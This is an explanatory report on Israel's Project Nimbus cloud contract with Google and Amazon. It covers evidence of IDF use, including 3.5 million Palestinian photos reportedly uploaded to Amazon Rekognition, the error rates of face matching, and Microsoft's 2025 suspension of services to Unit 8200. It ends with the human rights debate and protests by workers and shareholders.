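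The obstacles had changed since 2023, when ministries were waiting for data centres and approved software. Now 58% of the bodies lacked a dedicated AI budget, and 41% lacked a formal framework for managing their data. But 58% also wanted more flexible procurement, although the government had signed a contract meant to simplify buying technology more than four years earlier.

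## Evidence of military use since October 2023, and the companies' answers

Civilian ministries were slow to move to the Nimbus clouds, but the military's demand for computing rose sharply after 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. Since then, most of the argument over Nimbus has been about what the military runs on it.

### Google's account of the contract

Google routinely says that ministries use Nimbus on its commercial cloud, and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work, or at "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". A company representative told Canadian MPs that those ministries include finance, health care, transportation and education, but acknowledged not being personally familiar with the contract, according to openparliament.ca. When Bloomberg asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,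 about Nimbus in November 2023, he described it as a request for proposals from Israel's Finance Ministry, KQED reported.

That ministry did run the tender, but the Government Procurement Administration lists the Defence Ministry and the IDF as partners in the project.

Google's wording does not rule out routine military work such as payroll. Evidence that the IDF is a customer therefore weakens the impression that the contract is civilian, but does not contradict Google's literal claim. Evidence of intelligence work on Nimbus would be much harder to reconcile with that claim. Amazon has made no comparable claim and has said very little about the project.

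### What emerged in 2024 and early 2025

In February 2024 the Israeli technology outlet People and Computers quoted the head of the National Cyber Directorate as saying, "Phenomenal things are happening in battle because of the Nimbus public cloud". The official refused to give details. The statement is unusually direct because it names the project and comes from an agency that helps run it. But it is also a boast from someone with an interest in promoting the cloud, and it could refer to Google, Amazon or both.

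The next month The New York Times reported that the IDF was using facial recognition on Palestinians moving through Gaza. The IDF used software from the Israeli contractor Corsight and the face search in Google Photos, according to The Intercept (2024). Google Photos is a consumer product, and The Intercept's account does not link the IDF's use of it to Nimbus.

Better evidence about Google's part in Nimbus came in April, when TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft Google contract. According to the draft, the Defence Ministry had its own "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud. Organisations set one up before moving to the cloud so that accounts, permissions and network links are ready for their departments. The contract was for further work on the landing zone to benefit different units. Neither side had signed it, but a Google employee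 had commented that the signatures would be "completed offline as it's an Israel/Nimbus deal", The New Arab reported.

Although signatures are missing from the draft, it refers to an earlier phase in which Google had already built a landing zone so that the ministry could move applications to its cloud. The document is therefore good evidence that the Defence Ministry was a Google customer under Nimbus, but not of what the ministry ran there.

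That July, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that provides data processing for the whole Israeli army, spoke to about 100 military and industry personnel at a conference near Tel Aviv. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression*, she confirmed publicly for the first time that the army was using cloud storage and AI services from civilian technology companies in the Gaza war. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording of the speech.

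Security sources told the same outlets that the army had bought far more from Google, Amazon and Microsoft since October 2023, and that most of its purchases from Google and Amazon went through Nimbus. One source said that an intelligence system, the basis for many attacks in Gaza, crashed after its number of users grew 30-fold. Responsible Statecraft reported that the army considered moving the system to public cloud servers. The source said the cloud was attractive because the army could add ten servers at the press of a button for another thousand dollars a month.

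These sources are anonymous, and the move they described was only under consideration. But according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, the investigation also found that the military was already storing intelligence on Amazon's AWS because its surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza had produced more data than its own servers could hold.

Internal Google documents that emerged in January 2025 show that an employee thanked a colleague in November 2023 for handling an IDF request, and that employees asked months later for more access to AI tools for the IDF, according to a copy of a Verge article on techyes.pages.dev. Some Google employees therefore knew the IDF wanted AI during the war, while the company's press office was describing Nimbus as a contract for ministries. It is less clear what the army did with the tools or whether the requests came under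 Nimbus, although the security sources said that the army bought most of its Google services through the contract.

### The photographs sent to Amazon

The most specific evidence concerns Amazon. On 16 November 2026, Davies and Abraham reported in The Guardian that the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. They relied on leaked documents and interviews with military sources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. An IDF department called Rolling Stone reportedly told Amazon in early 2024 that it was uploading the pictures so that it could use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a facial recognition project. The figure counts photographs, and one person may appear in several.

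Rolling Stone is named after a database the army has kept for many years. The database covers family ties, property, work permits, checkpoint crossings and court records, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language account, *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). Because Israel controls the population registries of Gaza and the West Bank, the army's databases also hold millions of identity-card photographs, which are taken when Palestinians turn 16.

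After the ground invasion began in October 2023, IDF soldiers also photographed displaced Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza and compared the faces with military databases. NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026) notes that the reporters could not establish whether those pictures were among the 3.5 million.

The Jerusalem Post reports that early in the war the IDF used Rekognition to identify hostages Hamas had abducted and people suspected of terrorist activity. A search for hostages would be easy to defend, but it would not by itself explain an archive of millions of Palestinian faces, unless the army also wanted to identify the people seen with the hostages. The search for suspects explains the archive better, because an army that wants to identify anyone it photographs needs pictures of nearly everyone.

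BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a brief based on a Haaretz report, refers to facial recognition "experiments" and says it remains unclear whether the system ever became operational. The army may have run searches without ever giving soldiers a working tool. No account of the findings identifies a person whom the IDF detained or attacked because of a Rekognition match.

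The photographs were part of a wider transfer of intelligence and military data to AWS under Nimbus, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The article also describes Lavender, an AI system that the army reportedly used to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets, but gives no evidence that Lavender ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

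If the findings are right, Amazon has been storing the kind of material that Google says the Nimbus contract is not directed at. The findings don't show that Google's cloud held any such material.

An AWS spokesperson replied that the company has no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud, respects their privacy and does not discuss its relationship with them without their consent. The spokesperson also denied that IDF soldiers had worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices. The spokesperson said that customers "regularly visit our offices for briefings and meetings" and that any suggestion of more than routine contact "is wrong and unsubstantiated". The IDF refused to comment, telling The Jerusalem Post that it does not discuss the contracts and services behind its operations.

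AWS's point about visibility is plausible, since cloud providers do not normally look through their customers' files. But it doesn't answer the report that Rolling Stone told Amazon about the project, because a company can know what its customer wants to do with photographs without being able to see them. Neither AWS nor the IDF denied the upload, but a refusal to comment doesn't confirm that it happened.

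### How face matching works

The risk of misidentification depends on how such a search works. Face-matching software first detects a face in the picture and usually rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

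To search an archive, the software compares the new template with every stored one and gives each pair a similarity score, which in Rekognition runs from 0 to 100. The customer chooses a threshold, and any pair above it counts as a match. The score measures only how close the templates are, so a score of 95 does not mean a 95% chance that the two pictures show the same person. How often pairs with that score show different people depends on the software, the quality of the pictures and the size of the archive.

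At the same false-match rate, searching a larger set of images produces more false matches. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly counts as matches. Multiplying it by the number of stored images gives the average number of false matches per search. The table illustrates this for 3.5 million images, using assumed rates rather than measured rates for Rekognition. The last column treats the errors as independent.

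| Assumed false-match rate | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.5 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.35 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.035 | 3% |

With an error rate of one in a million, nearly every search would return at least one wrong person. The right person may also be on the list, often with the highest score, so an analyst who checks carefully could still find the correct name, but a soldier at a checkpoint has less time to check.

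Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more true ones, particularly when the new picture is blurred or the stored one is decades old. Searching a shorter list also reduces false matches. Against 10,000 images of suspects, a false match rate of one in a million would produce one false match for every 100 people searched. That would still mean about 200 false matches a day at a checkpoint that 20,000 people passed through daily.

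The New York Times reported in March 2024 that facial recognition had misidentified civilians in Gaza as suspected militants, leading to wrongful detentions, as Hürriyet Daily News recounts. That report concerned the Corsight and Google Photos system, so it is weak evidence of how accurate Rekognition was.

### Microsoft's decision in 2025

Microsoft faced similar allegations a year earlier and responded differently. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Defence Ministry, because its terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians.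 Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

Microsoft did this without reading the customer's data. Its reviewers learned from the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. This weakens the argument that cloud providers can't see how customers use their services. Google and Amazon must also know roughly how much storage and which AI tools they bill to each customer, and their employees exchange messages about what customers want.

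Google or Amazon could probably begin an inquiry like Microsoft's, although the secrecy rules for Google's planned Classified Team could hinder it. Acting on the findings would be harder because the Nimbus terms, which did not bind Microsoft, reportedly bar the companies from restricting particular government bodies.

In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition's face-matching feature, and in May 2021, the month it signed the Nimbus contract, it extended the ban indefinitely. It could try to ban the IDF from using the feature too, but it would risk penalties and a lawsuit that it did not face from American police departments.

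Cutting off a customer also has less effect if the customer can move to another provider. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to AWS. If the three companies had applied the same rule, the unit would have had fewer providers to choose from.

### The human rights argument and the case for the contract

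Critics rely mainly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should assess the harm their business might do, act on what they find, track the results and report on them. The principles are voluntary, but Google says it follows them. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Asser Institute lawyer, told The Intercept that a company cannot do the required due diligence if it accepts in advance that it cannot check how a customer uses its services.

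Andreas Schüller, of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, told The Intercept that a company has to react if the risk of misuse rises over time, and that failing to do so increases its legal exposure. On this view, Google and Amazon cannot rely on what they knew in 2021 and must take account of the war and the press reports since then. Amazon also had earlier warnings about facial recognition. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), for example, argued that the technology served to segregate and control Palestinians.

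EFF wrote to both companies in late 2024 asking them to honour their human rights commitments. According to EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026), Amazon ignored the letters, Google repeatedly promised an answer, and neither company had taken meaningful action by April 2026. EFF conceded that conclusive public evidence of abuse had not emerged for every company, but argued that waiting for definitive proof was "willful blindness" rather than responsible risk management.

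Israel justifies Nimbus first by citing the idle servers and scattered systems that the State Comptroller found before the tender, and the value of keeping state data inside the country. In its 2021 announcement, Google Cloud also cited training for government technicians and senior leaders, and said private companies could use the Israeli cloud region too. Pichai told Bloomberg that Google was a partner to "like-minded governments that share democratic values" and did not see the work "in a geopolitical context".

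Military customers are also normal for these companies. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a $9 billion cloud contract to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald. Fortune (2026) reported that by 2026 Google was telling staff it "proudly" works with the US military and had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified systems for any lawful purpose. This makes Google's reluctance to discuss the IDF harder to explain as a matter of principle.

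The civilian benefits are real, but they don't answer the critics, because a ministry could have cheaper servers without the IDF having face matching. A better defence is that an army at war has legitimate uses for computing and a supplier is badly placed to judge each one. That is a reason to be cautious about cutting services off, but hardly a reason not to investigate, as Microsoft carried out an inquiry in under two months.

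### Protest by workers and shareholders

Google and Amazon employees condemned the contract in an anonymous letter in The Guardian in October 2021, and the campaign No Tech for Apartheid grew out of it. On 16 April 2024, dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees at first and about 50 in all. The campaign said some of them had taken no direct part, which Google denied. People outside the companies have since protested too. Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026) reports that Stanford graduates walked out of a speech by Pichai in June 2026. OECD's *Protesters Target Amazon Over AI Support for Israeli Military Operations* (2026) reports that activists confronted Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, in Geneva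 the following month.

Shareholders have opposed the contract since at least 2022. A 2025 proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent company, called for an independent audit of how the company determines whether customers' use of its products for surveillance or military purposes contributes to human rights harms. It cited Nimbus as one of the risks. The Intercept reported that the board recommended voting against the proposal, saying existing oversight was enough. Such proposals have little chance at Alphabet because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. By late 2026, neither the protests nor the proposals had led Google or Amazon to announce any limit on the IDF's use of Nimbus.
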